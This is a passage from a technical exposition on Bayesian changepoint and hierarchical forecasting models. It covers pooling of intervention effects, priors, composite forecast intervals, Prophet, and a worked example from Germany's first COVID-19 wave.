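estimate of θⱼ = *w* *y*ⱼ + (1 − *w*) μ, with *w* = ω² / (ω² + σⱼ²)

Suppose a city closes its schools, and the first data give an estimated change in the daily growth rate of −0.18, with a standard error of 0.06. Earlier closures had a mean effect of −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The weight on the city's own estimate is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0036), or 31%, so the pooled estimate is −0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.033.

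If the growth rate was 0.20 before the closure, the city's own estimate implies that infections will grow by about a third over the next two weeks, while the pooled estimate implies that they will almost triple.

The table shows how the result depends on the spread.

| Spread ω of earlier effects | Weight on own estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0% | −0.100 |
| 0.02 | 10% | −0.108 |
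| 0.04 | 31% | −0.125 |
| 0.10 | 74% | −0.159 |
| Unlimited (no pooling) | 100% | −0.180 |

Pooling matters less as data accumulate. Once the standard error has fallen to 0.02, the weight on the city's own estimate is 80% and the pooled estimate is −0.164. Pooling has the most influence just after a changepoint, when the forecaster has little other information. If the closure was unusually effective, pooling also biases the estimate most during this period.

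Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, tested their model in a simulation where they knew the true effect in each country. The model's estimates matched the true effects within its stated uncertainty, but it pulled some of them towards the average, especially in countries with few cases.

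### Estimating the spread from a few breaks

So far the shared mean and spread were known. A forecaster with one series has to estimate them from however many breaks it contains. Suppose the three German changes in growth rate (−0.18, −0.10 and −0.05) are exact draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. Their average is −0.11 and their standard deviation 0.066. With the usual vague prior, flat on the mean and on the logarithm of the spread, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth change is

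−0.11 ± 4.30 × 0.066 × √(1 + 1/3) = −0.11 ± 0.33

The factor 4.30 comes from the *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom. It would be 1.96 if the spread were known.

Applied to the last German growth rate of −0.03, this interval runs from a 96% fall in infections within a week to a 3.7-fold rise. With ten changes of the same average and standard deviation, it would narrow to ±0.16. The interval based on three changes is still too narrow for the German case, because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimates of those changes.

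With so few breaks, the prior on the spread largely determines the width of the interval.

| Assumption about the spread | 95% prediction interval for the fourth change |
|---|---|
| Known to be 0.04 | −0.11 ± 0.09 |
| Unknown, flat prior on its logarithm | −0.11 ± 0.33 |
| Unknown, flat prior on the spread itself | −0.11 ± 1.36 |

Many analysts would call both of the flat priors uninformative, yet one interval is four times as wide as the other.

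Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, examines how to choose a prior for the spread between groups in hierarchical models generally. A flat prior on the logarithm of the spread fails when the group values are themselves estimates, because it puts infinite weight near zero and the data can never rule out a spread of zero. A flat prior on the spread itself needs at least three groups, and with four or five it tends to make the spread too large and the pooling too weak. When there are few groups, Gelman recommends a *half-t* prior, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, making implausibly large values unlikely without excluding them.

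The prior also matters a great deal in the Treasury bill model, which has seven regimes. The estimated coefficients on the previous month's rate lie between 0.886 and 1.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. But the estimated variance of the shared distribution is 0.198, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.45. Most of this variance comes from the prior, since seven regimes with identical coefficients would still give an average variance of at least 1/6, or about 0.167, under the settings in the table of levels.

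Taken at face value, the central estimates give a new regime a 45% chance of a coefficient above 1, which would make interest rates explode. To prevent this, Pesaran and colleagues also fitted a version that keeps the coefficient between 0 and 1. They found their results insensitive to most prior settings except *V*. When the diagonal elements of *V* were below 0.5, the regimes' coefficients clustered around the shared mean, but at values of 1 or more the results were stable.

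### Sharing over time and sharing between places

Analysts use the word *hierarchical* for two kinds of information sharing. The Treasury bill model shares information between successive regimes of one series, which helps a forecaster judge what the next break may bring. Other models share information between places, which helps analysts in one country judge an intervention that other countries have tried, but estimates from those countries don't indicate when the country's own driver will next change.

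Sharing over time also requires choosing what the regimes have in common. Pesaran and colleagues draw each regime's parameters without regard to the previous regime, whereas Koop and Potter add a random step to the previous value. The two approaches can give opposite forecasts. The table shows the results of applying both to the four German growth rates (0.30, 0.12, 0.02 and −0.03), along with a version of the second approach in which the average step is estimated from the data.

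| What the regimes share | Central forecast of the next growth rate | Infections over one week |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of growth rates | 0.10 | × 2.05 |
| Distribution of steps, with mean zero | −0.03 | × 0.81 |
| Distribution of steps, with estimated mean | −0.14 | × 0.38 |

The first row would suit a country about to lift its restrictions, and the last row would suit one about to add more. Four regimes are too few to choose among the rows statistically, so the forecaster has to decide from what is known about the process.

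Places can share the dates of their changepoints as well as the sizes. *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation with Irregular Designs, Multi-Sequence Hierarchies, and Grouped/Latent-Group Designs* (2026) describes several methods that do this, including BASIC, which models the tendency of changepoints to occur together in several series. The paper's own method, BayesBreak, makes the stricter assumption that all series in a group change on the same dates, so their marginal likelihoods multiply. In the example of eight weekly counts, a break after week 4 had a posterior probability of 61%. If a second clinic had recorded the same counts and the two were certain to share a break date, that probability would rise to 91%. *BayesChange* groups series by their changepoint dates alone, so two series can be in the same group even if one rises at a changepoint where the other falls.

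Some of the best-known hierarchical models of interventions treat the intervention dates as known and estimate only the effects, not changepoints. Flaxman and colleagues fitted a model of this type to 11 European countries, and *Epidemia* (2021), a guide to a software package for epidemic models, includes a version that partially pools the effects.

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* (Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues, 2021) likewise assumes that each measure reaches its full effect three days after its known start. Its hierarchical model gives each of 20 countries its own transmission rate but pools the effects of the measures completely, so each measure has the same effect in every country.

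### Interventions in 41 countries

In an influential example of sharing information between places, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) linked the dates of government measures to national counts of cases and deaths from January to May 2020, in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*. Their 2020 preprint covered 41 countries. *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper by many of the same researchers, sets out the preprint's model and tests it with data on nine measures.

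The driver is the reproduction number *R* in country *c* on day *t*:

*R*_(*t*,*c*) = *R*_(0,*c*) · ∏ᵢ exp(−αᵢ *x*_(*i*,*t*,*c*))

Here *x* equals 1 while measure *i* is in force and 0 otherwise. An αᵢ of 0.48, for example, means the measure cuts *R* by 38%. The model converts *R* into a daily growth rate, adds random noise to it, and spreads the resulting cases and deaths over reporting delays that average 11 days for cases and 22 days for deaths.

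The starting values *R*_(0,*c*) come from a shared normal distribution with mean 3.25 and an estimated spread, so they are partially pooled. The effects αᵢ are the same in every country. Sharma and colleagues also tried a version with country-specific effects:

α_(*i*,*c*) ~ Normal(αᵢ, σ_α²)

This has the form of a hierarchical layer, but they chose its spread, σ_α, by cross-validation on an earlier version of the data and then held it fixed.

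In their sensitivity analyses, Sharma and colleagues compared eight versions of the model under more than 600 conditions. They removed one country at a time, hid each measure in turn, added five others, and varied the delays and priors. For instance, they varied the average time between one infection and the next from 3 to 7 days. Versions without noise in transmission predicted worse and were more sensitive to missing measures, so the team set them aside.

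In the remaining six, closing schools and universities together was consistently among the most effective measures, and stay-at-home orders were among the least effective. This agreement suggests that the findings don't depend heavily on the features that varied between versions. It provides less reassurance about assumptions all the versions shared, such as that each measure takes full effect on its known start date.

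The team also tested predictions for six held-out countries (Germany, Romania, Mexico, Italy, Austria and Portugal). The model received the dates of each country's measures but only the first 14 days of its cases and deaths, from which it estimated the starting *R* and the initial number of infections. Later predictions depended on effects learned from other countries. Predictive scores were similar across versions of the model, though somewhat better with noise in transmission, and were better for deaths than for cases. Allowing effects to differ between countries changed the scores little.

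This tests transfer between countries, though only for conditional forecasts, and it is a weak test of individual effects. If a government closes schools and bans gatherings in the same week, a model can predict their total effect well and still divide it wrongly between the two. Most countries closed schools and universities at nearly the same time, so the team reported only their combined effect.

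Brauner and colleagues' published model allows effects to vary by country. Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues compared its estimates with those their own model gave on the same data. Their model assumes the same effects in every country.

| Measure | Brauner and colleagues: reduction in *R* (95% prediction interval) | Banholzer and colleagues: reduction in new infections (95% credible interval) |
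|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% (17 to 60) | 32% (17 to 47) |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% (16 to 54) | 23% (12 to 34) |
| Most businesses closed | 27% (−3 to 49) | 18% (5 to 30) |
| Stay-at-home order | 13% (−5 to 31) | 12% (5 to 18) |

The prediction intervals are wider partly because they include variation between countries. A government considering a measure for the first time needs these intervals because its own country may not respond like the average one. For business closures and stay-at-home orders, the prediction intervals include the possibility of no effect, while the credible intervals for the average effect exclude it.

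Banholzer and colleagues concluded that the choice of countries and the definitions of the measures influenced the results more than the details of modelling. When they ran both models on their own 20 countries, counting only primary school closures, the estimated effect of closing schools was 7% with the Brauner model and 17% with theirs.

### The exchangeability argument

Both kinds of sharing depend on a judgement called *exchangeability*. A set of parameters is exchangeable if the analyst, before seeing the data, has no reason to expect any one of them to differ from the others in a particular way. For successive shifts in one series, the argument runs:

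1. Apart from the data, nothing distinguishes the next shift from earlier ones.
2. Past and future shifts can therefore count as draws from one distribution.
3. There are enough past shifts to estimate that distribution.
4. The estimated distribution therefore gives usable probabilities for the size of the next shift.

The same argument applies to places, with countries' responses to a measure instead of shifts. It also requires the measure to be the same in each country, which it may not be. During stay-at-home orders, for example, only some governments required people to fill in a form before leaving home.

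The German example showed that a short series may have too few shifts to estimate their distribution. The other objections concern whether the shifts are exchangeable.

A ban on large events and a school closure prevent different contacts, so there is little reason to expect them to have similar effects. The model can give each kind of measure its own average effect, as Brauner and colleagues do. But a single country usually introduces each measure only once in an epidemic wave, so the information has to come from other countries, and for a new kind of intervention there is none. A measure's effect can also depend on which others are in force. In the data of Sharma and colleagues, mask mandates began only when several other measures were already in place. The estimate describes the extra effect of mask mandates in those conditions, and a forecaster cannot assume the same effect in a country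 with no other restrictions.

Each German change was smaller than the one before, which suggests that their order carries information. Infections also cannot fall faster than infected people recover. If people stay infectious for eight days on average, the growth rate in a simple epidemic model cannot go below −1/8, or −0.125. Starting from −0.03, it can fall by at most another 0.095, so even the central forecast of −0.11 for the fourth change is impossible.

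Expressing each effect as a percentage cut in *R* removes part of this problem. Suppose *R* is 3.25, one measure cuts it by 38% and another by 27%. If the 38% measure comes first, it lowers *R* by 1.24 and the other then lowers it by 0.54. If the 27% measure comes first, the falls are 0.88 and 0.90. Percentage effects are better candidates for a shared distribution because, unlike absolute effects, they do not depend on the order. Using them still means assuming that one measure does not change the percentage effect of another, which is doubtful for masks and social distancing.

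**Interventions respond to the series.** Governments close schools because infections are rising, and central banks raise interest rates because inflation is high. Past shifts therefore come mostly from periods of crisis and may be a poor guide to shifts in calmer periods. The probability of a new shift also depends on the current state of the series, whereas in Chib's model it is constant within a regime. Pesaran and colleagues suggested letting this probability depend on outside variables, such as oil price shocks, but did not do so in their application.

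**Places may not resemble each other.** Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach tested this with the data of Brauner and colleagues, leaving out Andorra. Many countries had introduced several measures on the same day or within a few days, so separate effects for every measure in every country were out of reach. They estimated an average effect for each measure plus one adjustment per country that applies to all its measures:

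θ_(*m*,*j*) = θ_*m* + θ_*j*, with θ_*j* ~ Normal(0, ω²)

The estimated spread ω between countries was 0.052 on a logarithmic scale (95% credible interval 0.038 to 0.071). The adjustment applies once for every active measure, so small differences accumulate. With all eight measures in force, a country one standard deviation below average in effectiveness would have about 50% more new infections than an average country with the same starting conditions. Allowing for these differences improved the leave-one-out score by 39.5 (standard error 6.8), which is strong evidence against complete pooling.

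A model can relax the assumption that all places are alike by letting the shared mean depend on their characteristics. Measures tended to work better in countries with more effective governments and higher incomes, and worse where informal employment was common. Two broad factors, wealth and demographic structure, accounted for about 65% of the variation between countries, although the credible interval ran from 7% to 94%.

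A model can also use the data to sort the places into groups and pool within each group. *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series* (2026) does this for the responses of many short series, without changepoints. It compares this method with estimating each series separately and with pooling them all towards one mean.

Neither approach helps much with a country unlike any in the sample. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach warn that they may have underestimated the variation between countries, because most of the 40 were European and had pursued similar strategies. If so, a prediction interval based on that variation would be too narrow for a country with a very different approach to the epidemic.

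## How uncertainty is carried into forecast intervals

The forecaster simulates the series forward from each posterior draw of the fitted model and uses the spread of the simulations to form the prediction interval.

### From posterior draws to an interval

The aim is the distribution of a future observation given only the data. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, write it as an average over the unknown parameters θ:

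*p*(*y*_new | data) = ∫ *p*(*y*_new | θ, data) · *p*(θ | data) dθ

The first factor is the forecast of someone who knows θ, and the second is the posterior. Simulation can replace the integral. Drawing θ from the posterior, and then one future value given that θ, produces a draw from the distribution on the left. For a changepoint model the steps are:

1. Draw one full set of unknowns from the posterior: the number and dates of past changepoints, the driver's value in each regime, the shared distribution, the noise levels and the current state of the series, such as the number of people infected today.
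2. Set the driver's path over the forecast period, either by keeping its latest value or by adding new changepoints.
3. Run the process forward one step at a time, with random noise at each step.
4. Convert the result into observations by applying the reporting delay and adding observation noise.
5. Store the path and repeat from step 1 several thousand times.
6. For each future date, sort the simulated values. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% prediction interval.

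The values in step 1 have to come from the same draw. In the eight weekly counts used earlier, a break after week 1 implies a current mean of about 7.5 cases, while a break after week 4 implies about 5.1. Pairing the date from one draw with the mean from another would produce combinations that are improbable given the data.

The intervals from step 6 apply to one date at a time. To get an interval for total cases over a fortnight, or for the date of the peak, the forecaster calculates that quantity on every path and then takes percentiles of the results. Adding up the daily upper limits usually gives too high a limit for the total, because few paths stay at the upper limit every day.

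Simulation also adds a small error. With 4,000 independent paths, the share of paths above the true 97.5th percentile will usually be between 2% and 3%. Successive Markov chain draws resemble each other, so the same precision requires more of them.

### How growth magnifies error

If infections grow as *I*₀e^(*rh*) over *h* days, an error in the growth rate *r* is multiplied by *h* in the exponent. If *r* has a posterior standard deviation of *s*, the 95% limits are therefore the central forecast multiplied and divided by e^(1.96*sh*). With *s* = 0.01, this factor is 1.15 after 7 days, 1.3 after 14, 1.7 after 28 and 3.0 after 56. A central forecast of 1,000 daily infections in 28 days would have limits of about 580 and 1,730, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

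Interest rates behave differently because they tend to return to an average. In the last regime that Pesaran and colleagues found in the Treasury bill data, each month's rate kept about 97% of the previous month's distance from the average, and the monthly noise had a variance of 0.039. If those values were exact and the regime lasted, the standard deviation of the forecast error would be 0.2 percentage points after one month, 0.6 after a year and 0.8 after five years, and would hardly grow after that. A new regime could make the errors much larger, since the noise variance in the most volatile past regime was 2.5.

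### What each source of uncertainty contributes

Suppose an epidemic forecaster has these standard deviations on a logarithmic scale: 0.05 for the current level of infections, 0.01 for the daily growth rate, 0.03 for random variation in each day's growth and 0.10 for noise in the reported count. If the errors are independent, their variances add. The table shows each source's share of the total variance, and how often a nominal 95% interval for day 28 would contain the outcome if the forecaster left that source out.

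| Source | Share, day 1 | Share, day 7 | Share, day 28 | Actual probability without it, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 19% | 11% | 2% | 95% |
| Growth rate | 1% | 21% | 68% | 74% |
| Process noise | 7% | 27% | 22% | 92% |
| Observation noise | 74% | 42% | 9% | 94% |

The full interval extends by a factor of 1.26 in either direction on day 1 and 1.95 on day 28. Its width depends mostly on noise in the reports at first, and mostly on uncertainty about the growth rate by day 28. Intervals that look reliable over a few days can therefore be unreliable over a month.

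Omitting process noise removes more uncertainty than the table suggests, because it also affects the fit. In a regime with 14 daily counts, the growth rate has a standard error of 0.0066 if all the scatter around the growth curve is observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. But daily process noise of 0.03 would leave a standard error of 0.0083 even with perfect reporting. A deterministic model treats lasting random deviations as reporting errors that cancel out, so it overstates how precisely the data determine the rate.

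The table also assumes that the forecaster knows when the regime began and that it will continue. To show how the forecast changes without such certainty, each row below adds one source of uncertainty to the week 9 forecast from the weekly counts.

| Uncertainty allowed for | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of 10 or more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in the count only | 5.1 | 2.3 | 4% |
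| + current mean | 5.1 | 2.5 | 5% |
| + date of the break | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8% |
| + whether there was a break | 6.1 | 3.0 | 13% |
| + 10% chance of a new break before week 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 15% |

The chance of a bad week more than triples from the first row to the fourth. In the last row, the new mean is drawn from the original prior, which averages 10, so even a small chance of a new break widens the distribution considerably.

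### Fixing the date at its best estimate

Many analysts estimate the date of a break, discard the earlier data and proceed as if the date were certain. Elliott and Müller (2008), in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, calculated the resulting errors for a single break somewhere in the middle 70% of a long series. In the worst case, a nominal 95% confidence interval for the parameter's current value excluded the true value almost 30% of the time. Testing first for a break, and using the whole series if the test found none, made the errors worse.

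An error in the date biases the estimate only when the date is too early. The breaks must be very large for this problem to disappear. In a series of 136 quarterly figures for US productivity growth, the miss rate could still exceed 10% after a shift of 2.8 percentage points. The shift that economists were debating, around 1995, was about 1.1 points.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2020) likewise warn in *Inference after Estimation of Breaks* that ignoring the randomness of an estimated break date can cause severe bias. Both papers propose non-Bayesian corrections. A Bayesian simulation needs no separate correction because step 1 draws a new date for every path. The result still depends on the priors, and the date's posterior will be too narrow if the model's assumptions about the noise are wrong.

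### Three kinds of forecast

The no-new-break, composite and conditional forecasts use the same posterior and differ only in step 2.

In a forecast that assumes no new breaks, each path keeps the driver value of its own latest regime. The interval includes uncertainty about that value and about when the regime began, but not the risk that the regime ends. This may be adequate over a few days or weeks.

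A composite forecast is used when nobody knows whether the driver will shift. Each path can contain new changepoints at random dates, with new driver values drawn from the shared distribution.

For a conditional forecast, the forecaster places a changepoint on a chosen date in every simulated path and draws its effect from a distribution for that intervention. The forecast does not estimate how likely the intervention is. Other changepoints can still occur unless the forecaster rules them out.

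A composite forecast weights each conditional forecast by the probability of its scenario. Suppose infections are growing at 0.05 a day, and the government is equally likely to do nothing or to impose a closure today that changes the rate to −0.05. After 28 days, infections will be about four times today's level without the closure and a quarter of it with the closure. If each rate has a standard deviation of 0.01, the 95% ranges are 2.3 to 7.0 times today's level without the closure and 0.14 to 0.43 with it. The composite mean is about 2.2, which lies in neither range. The composite 95% interval, from 0.16 to 6.4, is a correct forecast but doesn't show that values between 0.43 and 2.3 are unlikely. A government deciding whether to impose the closure needs the two conditional forecasts.

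### Deriving the composite forecast

Pesaran and colleagues build the composite forecast from the chain of regimes. Let *p* be the probability that the latest regime survives any given month. For a forecast *h* months ahead,

Pr(no new break) = *p*^*h*

Pr(next break at step *j*) = *p*^(*j*−1) (1 − *p*), for *j* = 1, …, *h*

The second line is the probability of staying for *j* − 1 months and then leaving. The probabilities of the *h* + 1 possibilities sum to one.

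If no break occurs, the forecaster simulates from the latest regime's parameters. If a break occurs at step *j*, the simulated series follows the old parameters until then and new ones afterwards. To get the new parameters, the forecaster first draws the mean and spread of the shared distribution from a posterior based on all past regimes, and then draws the new regime's coefficients and noise level from that distribution. The forecast thus includes both the variation between regimes and the uncertainty about how large that variation is.

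With at most one new break, and *K* breaks in the past, the forecast distribution is the weighted sum

*f*_*K*(*y*) = *p*^*h* · *f*(*y* | no break) + Σⱼ *p*^(*j*−1) (1 − *p*) · *f*(*y* | break at *j*)

A second break requires a staying probability *q* for the regime that the first one begins. No data exist for that regime, so *q* comes from the distribution of staying probabilities across regimes. Two breaks at steps *j* and *l* then have the weight

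*p*^(*j*−1) (1 − *p*) · *q*^(*l*−*j*−1) (1 − *q*)

if the third regime lasts to the end of the forecast. The weight for a single break at *j* is now multiplied by *q*^(*h*−*j*), the chance that the new regime survives. Further breaks extend the product in the same way.

In the last step, the forecaster applies the Bayesian model averaging described earlier, weighting each *f*_*K*(*y*) by the posterior probability of *K* past breaks and adding up the results.

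For the Treasury bills, the posterior probability was 82% for six past breaks and 18% for seven. Averaging over the two counts barely changed the forecasts, so uncertainty about the number of past breaks mattered much less here than the possibility of new ones.

### A shorter route to the same answer

van den Hauwe, Paap and van Dijk (2011), in *An Alternative Bayesian Approach to Structural Breaks in Time Series Models*, object that counting scenarios is cumbersome and obliges the forecaster to choose a maximum number of new breaks. In their model, a break occurs in each period with probability π, and the driver then takes a new value from a distribution *f*₀, regardless of its old value. The driver's distribution *h* periods ahead has only two parts:

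*p*(θ_(*T*+*h*) | data) = (1 − π)^*h* · *p*(θ_*T* | data) + [1 − (1 − π)^*h*] · *f*₀(θ)

A second break does not change this formula, because it replaces one draw from *f*₀ with another that has the same distribution.

The shortcut gives the driver's value on a future date, but the number of infections depends on the driver's whole path up to that date. If the growth rate falls from 0.05 to −0.05 after 2 days, infections on day 28 will be 0.3 times today's level. If it falls after 26 days, they will be 3.3 times today's level, although the growth rate on day 28 is the same. A simulation easily accounts for the path by sampling at each step whether a break occurs and, if so, drawing a new value.

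*DeRegiME* (2026), a deep-learning method, also avoids listing every possible division into regimes. It uses optimisation to fit a smooth function that approximates the regime probabilities.

As the horizon grows, the latest regime gets less weight and the forecast approaches one based entirely on *f*₀, so a vague *f*₀ produces very wide long-range intervals. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, point out the same problem immediately after any simulated break, when a vague prior can give "extreme and unreasonable forecasts". Estimating the shared distribution from past regimes reduces the problem, but van den Hauwe and colleagues note that a few breaks may hardly change the prior.

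Bauwens and colleagues also compare drawing new values around the average of all regimes with drawing them around the latest regime. With few breaks, the estimated spread tends to be large, so the choice makes little difference to the forecast. The Treasury bill model, which has seven regimes and a wide shared distribution, is probably close to this case.

### How long the latest regime will last

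The weights in the composite forecast depend on *p*, the probability of staying in the current regime. Under Pesaran and colleagues' central estimates, *p* has a mean of 0.9717 across regimes. If *p* were exactly 0.9717, the chance of no break would be 71% over 12 months and 18% over 60. More than 5% of paths would contain a new break from the second month on. If those paths spread widely enough, they alone determine both ends of a 95% interval.

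The monthly survival probability *p* is uncertain, and averaging over its possible values gives a higher chance of long-run survival than using its mean. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.99. The chance of surviving 60 months is 5% in the first case and 55% in the second, which averages 30%. Using the mean value of 0.97 would give 16%. Averaging also raises the chance under the estimated distribution, a Beta distribution with parameters 28.54 and 0.83.

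| Treatment of the staying probability | No break in 12 months | No break in 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.9717 | 71% | 18% |
| Beta(28.54, 0.83) | 75% | 39% |
| Updated for the latest regime: Beta(127.54, 1.83) | 85% | 49% |
| Updated for survival only: Beta(127.54, 0.83) | 93% | 73% |

The third row uses the updating rule of Pesaran and colleagues, which adds the length of the latest regime (here 99 months) to the first parameter and 1 to the second. Adding 1 would be right if the regime had ended, but it has only been seen to survive, so a strict update would leave the second parameter unchanged, as in the last row. In this example, the rule lowers the five-year chance of no break from 73% to 49%.

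Forecast intervals also depend on the distribution assumed for regime lengths. Van den Hauwe and colleagues object that Koop and Potter's Poisson distribution makes an old regime almost certain to end. If regimes average 20 quarters and one has reached its 40th, its chance of lasting another four quarters is 81% under the geometric distribution but only 4% under a Poisson distribution with a known mean. They argue that breaks appear at irregular intervals, so a forecaster has little reason to expect one on schedule. The geometric distribution seems safer for long-lived regimes unless the forecaster knows of a reason for regular change, such as a fixed cycle of policy reviews.

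### Prophet's simpler version

Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, describe Prophet, the forecasting package they developed at Facebook for business series such as the number of events that users create each day. It models a series as a trend plus seasonal patterns, holiday effects and noise. The basic trend is a line whose slope can change at *S* candidate dates, with a Laplace prior on each change δⱼ:

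δⱼ ~ Laplace(0, τ)

The setting τ controls how freely the slope can change. By default, Prophet spreads 25 candidate changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the series, according to Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet*, a copy of the package's documentation. In a series of 100 weeks, the fitted trend would not capture the effect of a policy introduced in week 85 unless the user extended that range or supplied the date.

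For the forecast, Prophet simulates new slope changes that resemble the past ones. Taylor and Letham first compute the average absolute size of the fitted changes,

λ = (1/*S*) Σ |δⱼ|

and then, for each future step in a series with *T* past observations,

δ = 0 with probability 1 − *S*/*T*

δ ~ Laplace(0, λ) with probability *S*/*T*

The central forecast continues the latest slope, and the interval comes from the simulated changes. This is a simple form of composite forecast that uses a single number, λ, instead of the estimated shared distribution.

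Taylor and Letham call it a "fairly strong" assumption that the trend will keep changing as often and as much as it has in the past, so they do not expect the intervals to have exact coverage. They still find wide intervals a useful sign of possible overfitting, because raising τ lets the trend fit past data more closely but also increases λ, which widens the intervals.

The formula itself causes a further difficulty when changes are rare and large, as they are likely to be in series altered by occasional interventions. *S* counts every candidate date, including those where the slope hardly changed. Suppose the slope changed once, by 0.5, and the other 24 fitted changes are zero, so λ is 0.02. Over a future period as long as the past, Prophet would simulate about 25 small changes, whose sum has a standard deviation of 0.14. A second change of 0.5 would be more than three standard deviations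 from zero, even though the past contained a change of that size.

Facebook's *Prophet forecasting at scale* (2017) explains that, by default, an optimiser finds the single most probable set of parameters, usually in less than a second. All the simulated futures then start from the same fitted trend and seasonal pattern. Nextjournal notes that the default 80% interval includes future trend changes and observation noise but no uncertainty about seasonality. If the user asks for full posterior sampling, which takes minutes, each future starts from a different posterior draw, so the interval also reflects uncertainty about the fitted slopes and seasonal effects.

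*Selective linear segmentation for detecting relevant parameter changes* (2024) draws the same contrast for regression models with breaks. Penalised regression, a non-Bayesian method related to Prophet's default fit, forecasts from one set of parameters, whereas Bayesian model averaging combines forecasts from many possible sets of breaks.

### An intervention without precedent

All these methods use past shifts to forecast future ones. Sometimes a forecaster knows the date of an intervention but has never seen a similar one. The conditional forecast then needs a distribution for the intervention's effect, and no data can supply that distribution.

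Maheu and Gordon (2007), in *Learning, Forecasting and Structural Breaks*, treat every break as a unique event, so past breaks give no information about the next. The analyst sets a probability λₜ that a break will occur in the next period and a prior for the parameters that would follow. The forecast is

*f*(*y*ₜ) = (1 − λₜ) · *f*(*y*ₜ | no break at *t*) + λₜ · *f*(*y*ₜ | prior)

where the first part averages over possible dates for the last break. The probability λₜ can change as news arrives from outside the data. Maheu and Gordon's example is the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the late 1960s, when many economists thought it was stable, Milton Friedman predicted on theoretical grounds that it would break down. An analyst who found the argument convincing could have raised λₜ before the figures showed any change.

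For a scheduled intervention, λₜ may be close to one on the planned date, and the prior on the effect determines most of the interval's width. Suppose infections are growing at 0.05 a day, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an unprecedented closure begins in seven days. The forecaster expects it to reduce the growth rate by 0.10 and wants a forecast for day 28, after 21 days of closure. The central forecast is half of today's infections, and the interval around it widens as the forecaster's uncertainty about the effect increases.

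| Standard deviation of the effect | 95% range for infections on day 28, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0 (effect treated as certain) | 0.29 to 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 to 1.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 to 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 to 14 |

The forecast interval in the first row includes only declines, while the one in the last row ranges from near-elimination to a 14-fold rise. More data from before the closure could reduce uncertainty about the current growth rate, but would not change the prior on the closure's effect.

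The forecaster can still check the prior by judging whether the forecasts it implies are plausible, which is how Maheu and Gordon recommend choosing priors. In the last row, a normal prior gives an 11% chance that the closure speeds up the epidemic. Most epidemiologists would reject that, so a prior restricted to reductions would be better. The effects of related measures elsewhere can suggest the prior's centre and minimum spread. The forecaster then widens the spread to allow for differences between those cases and this one. Publishing the interval under several priors shows readers how much it depends on judgement.

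In Maheu and Gordon's examples, the forecast variance can jump after a break and then fall quickly as observations from the new regime arrive. For the first two weeks after a closure, an epidemic forecaster with a two-week reporting delay would have almost no such observations and would have to rely on the prior.

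## A worked case: Germany's first COVID-19 wave

The German growth rates in earlier sections all come from one model, which Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) fitted to daily case counts up to 21 April 2020 in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19 reveals the effectiveness of interventions*. The German authorities restricted contacts in three stages in March. They cancelled large events around 9 March, closed schools, childcare and most shops from 16 March, and imposed a strict contact ban, with further shop closures, from 23 March.

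The team had about 50 daily counts and 16 unknowns, so the priors have a large influence on some of the results.

### From infections to reported cases

The epidemic follows an SIR model of susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered (*R*) people:

d*S*/d*t* = −λ*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = λ*SI*/*N* − μ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = μ*I*

Here *N* is the population, λ is the spreading rate and μ is the recovery rate, the share of infected people who stop infecting others each day because they recover or isolate. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow as e^((λ−μ)*t*). Case counts from this phase can be used to estimate the growth rate λ − μ but provide little information about λ and μ separately. With data to 9 April, for example, Dehning and colleagues estimated an initial λ of 0.40 and μ of 0.10. With data to 21 April, they estimated 0.43 and 0.13,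 which give the same growth rate of 0.30.

The spreading rate starts at λ₀ and changes three times. Each change begins on day *t*ᵢ and follows a straight line for Δ*t*ᵢ days, typically three:

λ(*t*) = λᵢ₋₁ + (λᵢ − λᵢ₋₁) · (*t* − *t*ᵢ)/Δ*t*ᵢ, for *t*ᵢ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*ᵢ + Δ*t*ᵢ

New infections enter the case reports *D* days later, minus a share that depends on the day of the week:

*C*(*t*) = *I*_new(*t* − *D*) · [1 − *f*(*t*)]

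*f*(*t*) = (1 − *f*_w) · (1 − |sin(π*t*/7 − Φ_w/2)|)

On the best reporting day of the week, *f* is zero. On the worst day, reports equal a fraction *f*_w of infections, with a prior mean of 0.7. The formula never adds the missing weekend cases back later in the week, so at *f*_w = 0.7 it removes about 11% of all cases. This steady loss lowers the whole curve without changing its growth rate, as do undetected infections if the detected share stays constant. If testing expanded, the extra detected cases would look like faster growth.

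The last part of the model links the predicted count *C*(*t*) to the reported one:

reported count ~ Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, centre *C*(*t*) and width σ√*C*(*t*)

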